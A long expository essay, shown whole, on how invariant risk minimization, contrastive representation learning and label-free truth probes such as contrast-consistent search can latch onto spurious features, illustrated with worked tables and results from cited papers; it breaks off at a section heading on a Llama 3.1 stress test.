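Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments doesn't fix. They reduced the colored digits to two yes/no clues, shape and color. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A predictor gives a score from −1 to 1. The table shows its score when the shape indicates +1, and its loss, half the average squared error.

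| Predictor | Score if color agrees | Score if color disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM in full | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Constraint behind IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row depends on color even more than one from ordinary training, yet it satisfies the constraint that IRMv1 approximates. Full invariance requires every score to mean the same thing in every environment. The practical constraint only requires the average of (score − label) × score to be zero in each environment, so errors can cancel. In the first training environment, the correct scores are 0.95 when the clues agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The predictor is slightly too confident when they agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and the two errors cancel exactly. They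 cancel in the same way for every possible strength of the color clue, so adding environments doesn't remove this solution.

Among the solutions that satisfy the constraint, the training procedure selects the one with the lowest loss. It would select the right one only if color matched the label between 29% and 71% of the time, averaged over the training environments.

In this example, only the confidence of the predictions suffers, since all three predictors give the same yes/no answers. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. On the original version of the colored digits, IRMv1 was still clearly better than ordinary training.

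Limited data can also make the constraint select the wrong predictor. With three training environments in which the clues had exactly the intended strengths, it selected the right one. When those strengths changed by at most half a percentage point, as they might through random sampling, it selected a constant score of 0. A softer penalty can tolerate such noise, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

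### A benchmark against ordinary training

Domain generalization means predicting well in environments that were absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for this, including IRM, on seven image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, trained 45,900 networks, hiding one environment at a time for testing, and gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings. The table shows average accuracy on the hidden environments.

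| Data used to pick settings | Colored digits, ordinary | Colored digits, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however they chose the settings. IRM had a large advantage on the colored digits only when they chose its settings using labels from the hidden environment. Ordinary training also did better than earlier studies had reported, which they attributed partly to larger networks and random alterations of the images.

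The benchmark is weaker evidence against invariance itself, because in every collection except the colored digits, the environments differ in how the images look (photographs and cartoons, for example) but probably not in how images relate to labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that ordinary training should usually succeed when people label images by looking at them, since the image then determines the label in much the same way in every environment.

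Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that every such method assumes some kind of invariance between the training environments and the unseen one, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has made the conditions more precise without removing them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the environments differ with a number γ. In one of their settings, the number of examples needed to find the invariant features is proportional to:

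k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

The data have d dimensions, of which k are invariant. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples, which grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Zhou and colleagues also constructed problems in which the data determine the invariant feature and an exhaustive search would find it, but no fast algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

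Other researchers have replaced the IRM penalty. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes EILLS, a 2024 method for linear models that penalizes any dependence between the prediction errors and the input variables. This addresses the need for large samples, but EILLS still assumes that some set of variables predicts the label the same way in every environment.

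Experiments still tend to build in the variation between environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests IRM on text classification and makes the spurious correlations stronger in some training sets than in others, because IRM depends on that difference. Such tests show what IRM can do when the spurious feature is already known.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) makes the broader claim that we recognize something as true because it stays the same across different channels of information, and presents IRM as an application of this principle. The principle gives us good reason to distrust what varies but less reason to trust what stays the same, because channels can share an error.

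### A feature that never varies

Suppose a network is trained to recognize cows in photographs from several countries, and farmers in all of them put ear tags on their cows. The tag matches the label "cow" in 98% of the photographs from each country, and body shape, as detected by the network, matches it in 95%. Green backgrounds match it in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% from another, so invariance can exclude the background. It can't exclude the tag, because the tag's relation to the label is as stable across countries as that of body shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary the right factors.

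A million more photographs from the same countries would only make the estimate of 98% more precise. The rule with the lowest error that satisfies the constraint uses both features. If half the photographs show cows and the two features err independently, that rule gives an animal with a cow's shape and no tag a 28% chance of being a cow, so in a country without ear tags the network would call every cow a camel. A truth probe that works on several types of statement could fail in the same way if some other property was correlated with truth in all of them.

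Peters and colleagues' method would handle the ear tags more safely. Body shape alone and the tag alone would each pass its test, but the method reports only variables that appear in every passing set, so it would report neither. To choose between them, someone would have to add labeled photographs of untagged cows or specify that a tag is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

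## Contrastive learning and the features it drops, 2018 to 2026

Unlike the invariance methods, contrastive learning trains without labels. It uses an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. The encoder learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar ones to copies of different images. Someone with a few labels can then train a linear classifier on the representations.

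FixMatch also trained a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of an input, but those outputs were classes. A contrastive encoder doesn't output classes, so it can't swap one for another, but it can still learn the wrong features.

### Finding a copy's partner

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, studied the usual loss, often called InfoNCE:

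−ln [ e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / (e^(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ)) ]

Here x and x⁺ are two altered copies of the same image, the xᵢ⁻ are copies of other images, called negatives, and f(x) is the representation of x. All representations have length 1, so f(x)·f(x⁺) is 1 when the two representations are identical and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ controls how much weight the most similar negatives get. The table shows the loss for two negatives and τ = 0.5.

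| Case | Similarity to the other copy | Similarity to the negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies match | 0.9 | 0.1 and −0.2 | 0.27 |
| Copy resembles the wrong image | 0.1 | 0.9 and −0.2 | 1.87 |
| Every image gets the same representation | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.10 |

The negatives make the constant solution expensive, so no separate rule against it is necessary.

Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus ln M approaches:

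−(1/τ) × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average over x of ln(average over x⁻ of e^(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ))

The first term is smallest when the two copies of every image have the same representation, a property called alignment. The second is smallest when the representations are spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length 1, a property called uniformity. Training directly on simple measures of these two properties gave representations at least as good as those from the contrastive loss.

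The contrastive loss depends only on inner products between representations. Rotating all the representations together leaves these products unchanged, so the individual numbers in a representation have no fixed meaning. This doesn't matter for a linear classifier, which can undo the rotation. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) removes most of this ambiguity by requiring the numbers to be non-negative. Under the paper's assumptions about the classes, only the order and scale of the numbers remain undetermined.

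### When the method provably works

The early theory assumed something close to co-training's conditional independence. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, treated the two copies as independent draws from one class, like two random photographs of dogs. Suppose there is one negative per pair, and it comes from the same class as the pair with probability c. If L is the contrastive loss, measured with base-2 logarithms, the average error in telling two classes apart is at most:

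(L − c) / (1 − c)

With ten equally common classes, c is 0.1, so a loss of 0.28 guarantees an error of at most 20%. The classifier in this bound needs only the average representation of each class.

Their experiments satisfied the assumption that the two images in a pair are independent given their class, because they used labels to draw both images from the same class. On CIFAR-100, classifying by class averages distinguished two classes with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for a network trained on labels. In practice, the pair is two copies of one photograph, which are far from independent given the class.

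HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, replaced independence with a condition on a graph, much as Balcan and colleagues had done for co-training. The points are all the altered images that could occur, and a line joins two of them if one original could produce both. Two very different French bulldogs can then be connected through a chain of intermediate pictures. The theorem has two main conditions:

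- Few lines join different classes, so that someone could tell the class from an altered copy with an error of at most α.
- The graph has at most m well-connected parts. In any division into more than m parts, at least one part has a share ρ or more of its lines leading outside it.

If the representation has more than 2m numbers, the error of the best linear classifier is at most on the order of α/ρ², ignoring logarithms. For α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, this is 1%. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent a best solution. It applies to a variant of the contrastive loss:

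−2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

Here a class can consist of several separate parts of the graph, such as breeds of dog. HaoChen and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues' theorem about pseudo-labels essentially requires each class to be a single part.

The web pages in two languages show why this helps and what can go wrong. Suppose the four groups (course or other, English or Spanish) are equally common and no alteration turns a page from one group into a page from another. Let "subject" be +1 for course pages and −1 for others, and "language" be +1 for English and −1 for Spanish.

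| Representation of a page | Average f(x)·f(x⁺) | Average (f(x)·f(x⁻))² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four numbers: 2 for the page's own group, 0 for the rest | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| (subject, language) | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| (1, subject) | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| (1, language) | 2 | 2 | −2 |

With four numbers, the best solution keeps the groups apart, so all sixteen labelings remain possible and later labels can be used to pick one. With two numbers, the lowest possible loss is −2, and the last three rows all reach it. An encoder that outputs (1, language) reaches this loss but drops the intended feature, so a linear classifier using its output can do no better than chance at finding course pages.

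von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what the pairs can determine in principle. In their model, a smooth, invertible function produces each image from two groups of hidden factors. An alteration leaves the first group, the content, unchanged and may change the second, the style. Unlike independent component analysis, the model lets the factors depend on one another, and content may influence style.

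They proved that, under their conditions, contrastive learning recovers the content up to an invertible mapping. The representation holds all of the content and none of the style, but a single number in it may mix, say, an object's shape and size. The pairs provide the extra information that comes from a variable such as the time segment in nonlinear independent component analysis.

"Content" in this theorem means whatever the alterations leave unchanged. If the alterations never change the ear tags in photographs of cows, the tags count as content. Choosing the alterations is therefore arguably a weak form of supervision, as von Kügelgen and colleagues remark.

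### A few easy bits

A trained encoder often keeps only part of what the copies share, a problem called feature suppression. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, so SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, learns much worse representations of objects unless the alterations also change the colors at random. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied feature suppression in SimCLR by building images with an easy-to-learn feature that the alterations did not remove.

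In one experiment, researchers laid handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs, putting the same digit on both copies of each photograph. As they increased the number of different digits, the contrastive representations became better for recognizing digits and much worse for recognizing the objects in the photographs. A network trained on object labels was hardly affected.

In another experiment, each image contained two digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other varied in size. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier recognized the 20-pixel digit.

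| Width of the other digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (τ = 0.2) | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Network trained on labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

SimCLR recognized the larger digit at least 98.7% of the time throughout. A lower temperature postponed the collapse but did not prevent it.

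The third experiment attached a random number, written in binary, to each picture as extra channels next to red, green and blue. Both copies carried the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses and batch sizes gave the same result. An autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the picture, was much less affected.

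The random bits satisfy both parts of the loss. They are identical in the two copies, so an encoder that reads only the bits achieves perfect alignment, and it can also use them to tell images apart. In a batch of 1,024 images with 5-bit numbers, each image shares its number with about 32 others on average, so the encoder could still lower the loss by using the picture as well. With 15 bits, each image shares its number with only 0.03 others on average. The encoder can then find the right partner almost every time without the picture, and training can barely lower the loss further. Each added bit doubles the batch size needed to avoid this, and Chen and colleagues calculate that 30 bits would require more than a billion images per batch.

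They acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic. Real images can carry similar marks, though. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) put a different small watermark in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image, and SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero.

### Harder negatives

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), Robinson, Sun and colleagues proved that better optimization can't solve the problem in general. Suppose an image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the representation. An encoder that outputs only color and one that outputs only shape are both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, so both reach the minimum loss. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the encoder recovers all of the content, but here the representation has room for only one feature.

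Researchers trained 33 encoders with different settings on images with ten possible colors, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent color better, but shape and texture worse. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore be a bad way to find one that recognizes shapes.

One remedy is to choose negatives that are hard to tell from the original. If every negative has the same color as the original, color can't help to find the right partner, so the encoder has to use something else. Robinson and colleagues found that harder negatives, or a lower temperature, improved the encoding of shape and texture but worsened that of color. They proved that if the original, its partner and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss discards that feature.

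Robinson and colleagues therefore changed the representations instead of the images. Their method, implicit feature modification, moves the partner's representation a small distance ε away from the original's and moves the negatives' representations the same distance towards it. In the first example in this section, ε = 0.1 changes the similarities from 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 to 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1, which raises the loss from 0.27 to 0.38. An encoder that already finds the partner easily can then still lower its loss by using a second feature. Training uses the average of the ordinary and the modified loss, so the original features remain useful. Robinson and colleagues report less feature suppression and better results on ordinary and medical images.

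Later work has continued to change the loss or the choice of negatives. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes a method that draws negatives from the same cluster as the original image. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) argues that the uniformity term is itself a cause of suppression, because different features can satisfy it equally well. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies contrastive learning to diagnosing a type of leukemia, defines suppression relative to a chosen family of target features. This definition is sensible because every encoder that ignores style drops something, but it requires someone to decide which features matter.

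### Equal loss, different usefulness

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) went further, showing that encoders with the same contrastive loss can differ greatly in how useful their representations are. If no altered copy could have come from two different photographs, any encoder's outputs can be shuffled so that the copies of each photograph get the representations that belonged to the copies of another. The loss stays the same, because the two copies of a photograph still match and the representations are as spread out as before. But the representations of dogs and cats are now mixed at random, and if there are far more photographs than numbers in the representation, some shuffled encoder leaves a linear classifier close to chance.

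Shuffling the photographs in any way therefore leaves the loss unchanged. No guarantee that depends only on the alterations and the value of the loss can hold here, because it would also have to hold for the shuffled encoders.

Saunshi and colleagues illustrated this with lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends only on the first few entries, and the alteration multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1. Changing only the irrelevant entries seems like a good choice, but their signs stay the same, so an encoder can reconstruct the original list exactly from any altered copy.

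| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the five encoders, the linear one has the highest loss but is almost perfectly useful. It can't undo the random scaling, so it has to rely on the entries that stay the same, and in this way the network's limits determine which features it learns.

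To test whether real images are in this situation, they trained a network to match altered copies to their originals among 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. This suggests that copies of different pictures overlap too little for HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee to explain why contrastive learning works. However, that guarantee concerns the graph of all images that could occur, and HaoChen and colleagues had already said that the graph of a finite collection would be nearly empty. A test on 5,000 pictures can't show whether intermediate pictures exist outside the collection.

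In a more direct test, Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 picture so that every altered copy could be traced to its original. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than a ResNet, but their representations were close to useless for classification. The ResNet, which processes an image with small sliding filters, did not use the added pixels and classified the pictures well. With SimCLR's standard alterations and no added pixels, all three did about equally well. Even then, changing the training procedure produced an encoder with a low loss and poor accuracy.

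A network's preference for some features may protect it from one shortcut but not from another. Chen and colleagues also used ResNets, which made no use of the picture when it came with an easily readable number. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, ResNets always represented texture better than shape.

*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) included the network in the theory and showed that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its design and ignores many others. This could explain why representations work well even with fewer dimensions than the data has clusters. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that when the pairs are not diverse enough, the contrastive loss fails to recover the hidden structure however much data there is, unless the network's design rules out the wrong solutions.

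### Images paired with text

Captions can supply some of the missing information. CLIP treats an image and its caption as a matching pair and the captions of other images as negatives, so the two views come from different sources, like a web page's text and the links to it. A watermark in the image helps with the matching only if the caption mentions it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes captions as weak supervision that leads the encoder towards concepts beyond appearance.

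Captions also contain shortcuts. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that long captions, whether written by people or language models, usually begin with a one-sentence summary. During training, the model concentrates on that sentence and matches the rest of the caption to the image poorly. Removing the summary and training on a sample of the other sentences helped the model match images to both long and short captions. *SuperCLIP* (2025) keeps the contrastive loss and adds a small layer that trains the image encoder to predict classification targets taken from the text.

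*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) explains why training for too long can do harm. Suppose four reports in a batch describe the same findings. A model that uses only the findings can't tell which of the four belongs to a given scan, so its loss for that scan can't fall below ln 4, or 1.39. To go lower, it has to use cues that identify the particular report or scan, such as wording, sentence order, or a marker at the edge of the image. Those cues don't help the model classify new scans from a plain description of a disease, so its accuracy can rise at first and then fall while the training loss keeps improving, much as accuracy did in the simulations of co-training.

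For a synthetic data set, the researchers were able to calculate this floor before training because the program that generated the data also recorded what each example contained. The decline coincided with the loss dropping below the floor.

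## Probes for truth in language models, 2022 to 2026: which classical conditions hold

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2022 to find, without any labels, what a language model represents as true. CCS makes a pair by changing the answer to a question, whereas contrastive learning makes one by altering a picture without changing its subject.

For each yes/no question, CCS builds a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method then has four steps:

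1. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.
2. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the halves would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text.
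4. Answer "yes" if ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) is above ½.

Training minimizes the average over all questions of:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency constraint, which requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence. Each term alone has a useless solution that the other penalizes.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
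| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten data sets. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs were correct on 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive than the models' outputs to the wording of the prompt.

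*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports that putting absurd wrong answers before the questions lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate the errors. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the probe detects information missing from the output.

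### Every yes/no feature reaches the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to satisfy these requirements. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss itself gives no support to this argument. Let h(q) be any feature that is 1 or 0 for each question q. It could be the correct answer, whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. Take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is:

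consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

Both terms are squares, so the loss cannot be below 0. The probe's answer is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, the chosen feature.

Suppose Alice has given her opinion on each of four questions. The table shows p⁺ and p⁻ for three probes. The last one scores a text by whether Alice agrees with it.

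| Question | Truth | Negation of truth | Alice agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Australia? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is the Sun a planet? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions right | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Four questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, and each has a probe with zero loss.

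A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both probabilities for each question by 1 minus their value leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the consistency term is 0.01 either way. The original confidence term would change because it rewards only probabilities near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.

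The theorems show that such probes exist as functions of the questions, but as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute them from activations or that training would find them. A linear probe can't give the same answer to every training question. It answers "yes" when it scores the "yes" text higher than the "no" text, and the subtraction in step 2 makes these score differences average zero over the training questions, so they can't all be positive.

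The linear form rules out little else on a small training set. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most data sets. In a single prompt format, these give 1,200 activation vectors, each with 4,096 entries for a layer of a model like Llama-3.1-8B. Unless the vectors are linearly dependent in some further way, a linear probe can fit any set of answers that contains at least one "yes" and one "no". Which set it learns depends on the training procedure and on which sets are easy to find from the activations.

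### Two halves of one question

The first theory of co-training required two views that are independent given the label. Contrast pairs do not meet this condition because both halves contain the same question, so the activations for one half reveal almost everything about the other, even when the correct answer is known. The halves are close to identical views, and co-training gains nothing from unlabeled data when the views are identical.

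Expansion, the weaker condition that Balcan and colleagues put in place of independence, fails as well. In Blum and Mitchell's graph, each "yes" text would be a point on the left, each "no" text a point on the right, and each question a line between them. No two questions share a text, so every question is a separate component and can take either answer, which gives 2ⁿ labelings for n questions, as in the theorem. Changing "Yes" to "No" leads only to the other half of the same question, whereas redrawing a coordinate in Balcan and colleagues' case led from one example to another.

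Any link between questions therefore has to come from the network, which may represent the truth of "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in France" in similar ways. Asking each question in several prompt formats creates more pairs but doesn't link different questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that the extra formats had no major effect on accuracy.

Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement also assume that the judges err independently. Here one network produces the activations for both halves of a contrast pair. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will rate "yes" as true and "no" as false when the question is whether Sydney is the capital, and the loss for that question will be zero even though both ratings are wrong.

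Different probes of a single model make correlated errors, as different language models do. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between the two halves vary most and ignores consistency. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. Agreement between two probes is therefore weak evidence that either has found the truth.

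### Whether truth stands out

Features other than truth can also satisfy the consistency constraint, so CCS depends on an assumption similar to the cluster assumption. The confidence term penalizes probabilities near ½, so the probe's loss is lowest along a direction that leaves a gap between two groups of questions. CCS therefore finds truth only if truth is the feature with the clearest gap.

There is good evidence that a gap often separates true from false answers in a model's representations. Burns and colleagues found that PCA alone was right on 70.1% of questions, only about a point below CCS, so truth frequently lies along the direction of greatest variation. CCS sometimes worked after training on a single contrast pair, although the results varied a lot between data sets. The gap can also appear where the model's outputs are much less accurate. In a test on product reviews, they used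 a model trained only to fill in missing words, and put the words "positive" and "negative" in the middle of the text instead of at the end. The model's outputs were right 71.6% of the time and CCS 93.7%.

The success of PCA also suggests that the consistency constraint contributes little. Subtracting one half of each contrast pair from the other removes much of what the question contributes to both, and ordinary methods can then find whatever remains, which need not be truth.

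Farquhar and colleagues showed this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS, PCA and a standard clustering method had all classified the reviews' sentiment well, but afterwards they were right about 50% of the time. PCA and clustering sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting points. A probe trained on labels still worked, so the activations still contained each review's sentiment.

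Because nobody would add "Banana" to real questions, Farquhar and colleagues next added an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The label-free probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the proposed answer. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect appeared only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

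In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting other texts by topic but never stated her view of the text in question. She sorted them correctly, except that she refused to call anything a company because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give. On other topics, CCS performed relatively well. The other label-free methods mostly gave correct answers on all topics, and on a second model the prompt made no difference.

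Adding more logical constraints might exclude "Banana", but it would help less against Alice, because a person's beliefs are roughly consistent too. A model can predict internet text better by representing the beliefs of many people and groups. Burns has replied that such features would be few enough that someone could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model can represent very many features. Even if Burns is right, picking one from the list requires information beyond the constraint.

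### Statements that contain "not"

A truth probe should also work on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that CCS probes do. Probes trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the data sets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same data. The answers were "positive" and "negative" in one data set and "yes" and "no" in another, so the probes had not simply learned which word was more often right.

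Negation is a harder test.

| Statement | True | City and country match |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

A probe that detects whether the places in a statement match gives the same answers as a truth probe on statements without "not", but it is wrong on every statement with "not". Matching is the kind of spurious feature that invariance methods are designed to remove, with negated statements serving as the second environment.

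Poulis and colleagues trained probes with labels on statements like the first two and tested them on the negated ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every false statement above every true one gives 0. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes that were almost perfect on ordinary statements scored close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

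According to Poulis and colleagues, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two directions, one that separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and one that reverses when they do. That analysis covered only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction explained 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, compared with about 10% for the general one. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle of the network the general direction dominated. The two-direction account seems to describe one stage of the processing, so the choice of layer matters, and there is no obvious way to make that choice without labels.

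Without labels, negation is also a problem because the most prominent direction in a model's activations may not be the one that tracks truth. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the strongest direction among the differences between their activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. On new facts, this direction had an AUROC of 0.981 for ordinary statements and 0.079 for negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. When Vicidomini mixed ordinary and negated pairs, the strongest direction lined up almost exactly with the direction that reverses under negation (a cosine of 0.959, where 1 is identical) and only weakly with the one that tracks truth in both kinds of statement (0.157). A method that takes the strongest direction in such a mixture would therefore detect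 whether the subject and description match, instead of whether the statement is true, even though a direction for truth existed.

Performance drops less when subjects and sources are mixed. Vicidomini's direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 common facts and 0.638 on a mixture of two public data sets. A probe trained on labels, which can combine several directions, reached 0.841 on that mixture.

Poulis and colleagues found that even probes trained with labels transferred poorly to some harder tasks. Probes trained on single city facts transferred well to negated facts and to two facts joined by "and" at layer 25, but much less well to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the same kind of statement with two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. On arithmetic with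 two or three operations, true and false statements became increasingly mixed together. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

Some results favor a shared representation of truth. When the prompt asked the model to judge whether a statement was correct, probes trained on one-step arithmetic separated true from false city facts perfectly or almost perfectly. The directions that probes found for city facts without this question were almost at right angles to those found with it. The prompt therefore changes which direction a probe finds, and sometimes makes that direction more general.

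A probe can also score well because the text itself reveals the answer. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a period so that the activations came from the same final character for both sentences in a pair. Without the period, the score was slightly above chance even before the network had processed anything. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes a more general check that compares each score with a floor (what simple inputs already predict) and a ceiling (what the full input can predict). If the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90, a score of 0.70 is a third of the way between them. Garg retested four well-known claims about what language models represent, including truth, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some of the claims held, but the text largely explained others.

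### Which end of the direction is "true"

Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the CCS loss unchanged, and the same ambiguity arose in Hui and Walter's medical tests. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning the labels on the test set and reported the better score, which uses the test labels. Under this rule, a probe that is wrong on 70% of questions counts as right on 70%, and no probe can score below 50%.

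As with Castelli and Cover's mixtures, a few labels are enough to choose the naming, but they have to come from questions like the ones of interest. If someone could label only simple statements and chose the naming from those, it would be wrong for every negated statement in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues studied.

Burns and colleagues also described a way to decide, without labels, which of a probe's two groups is "true" and which is "false". Suppose the probe puts two statements in opposite groups. One is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. Whichever group receives the "and" statements is "false". This works because swapping true and false turns "and" into "or", so the swap is no longer a symmetry. The method requires the model to represent the truth of combined statements along the same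 direction as the truth of single statements. The transfer to facts joined by "and" suggests that this holds for simple facts about cities. The method can't distinguish the model's knowledge from a simulated person's beliefs, which can obey the same rules.

### A stress test on Llama 3.1

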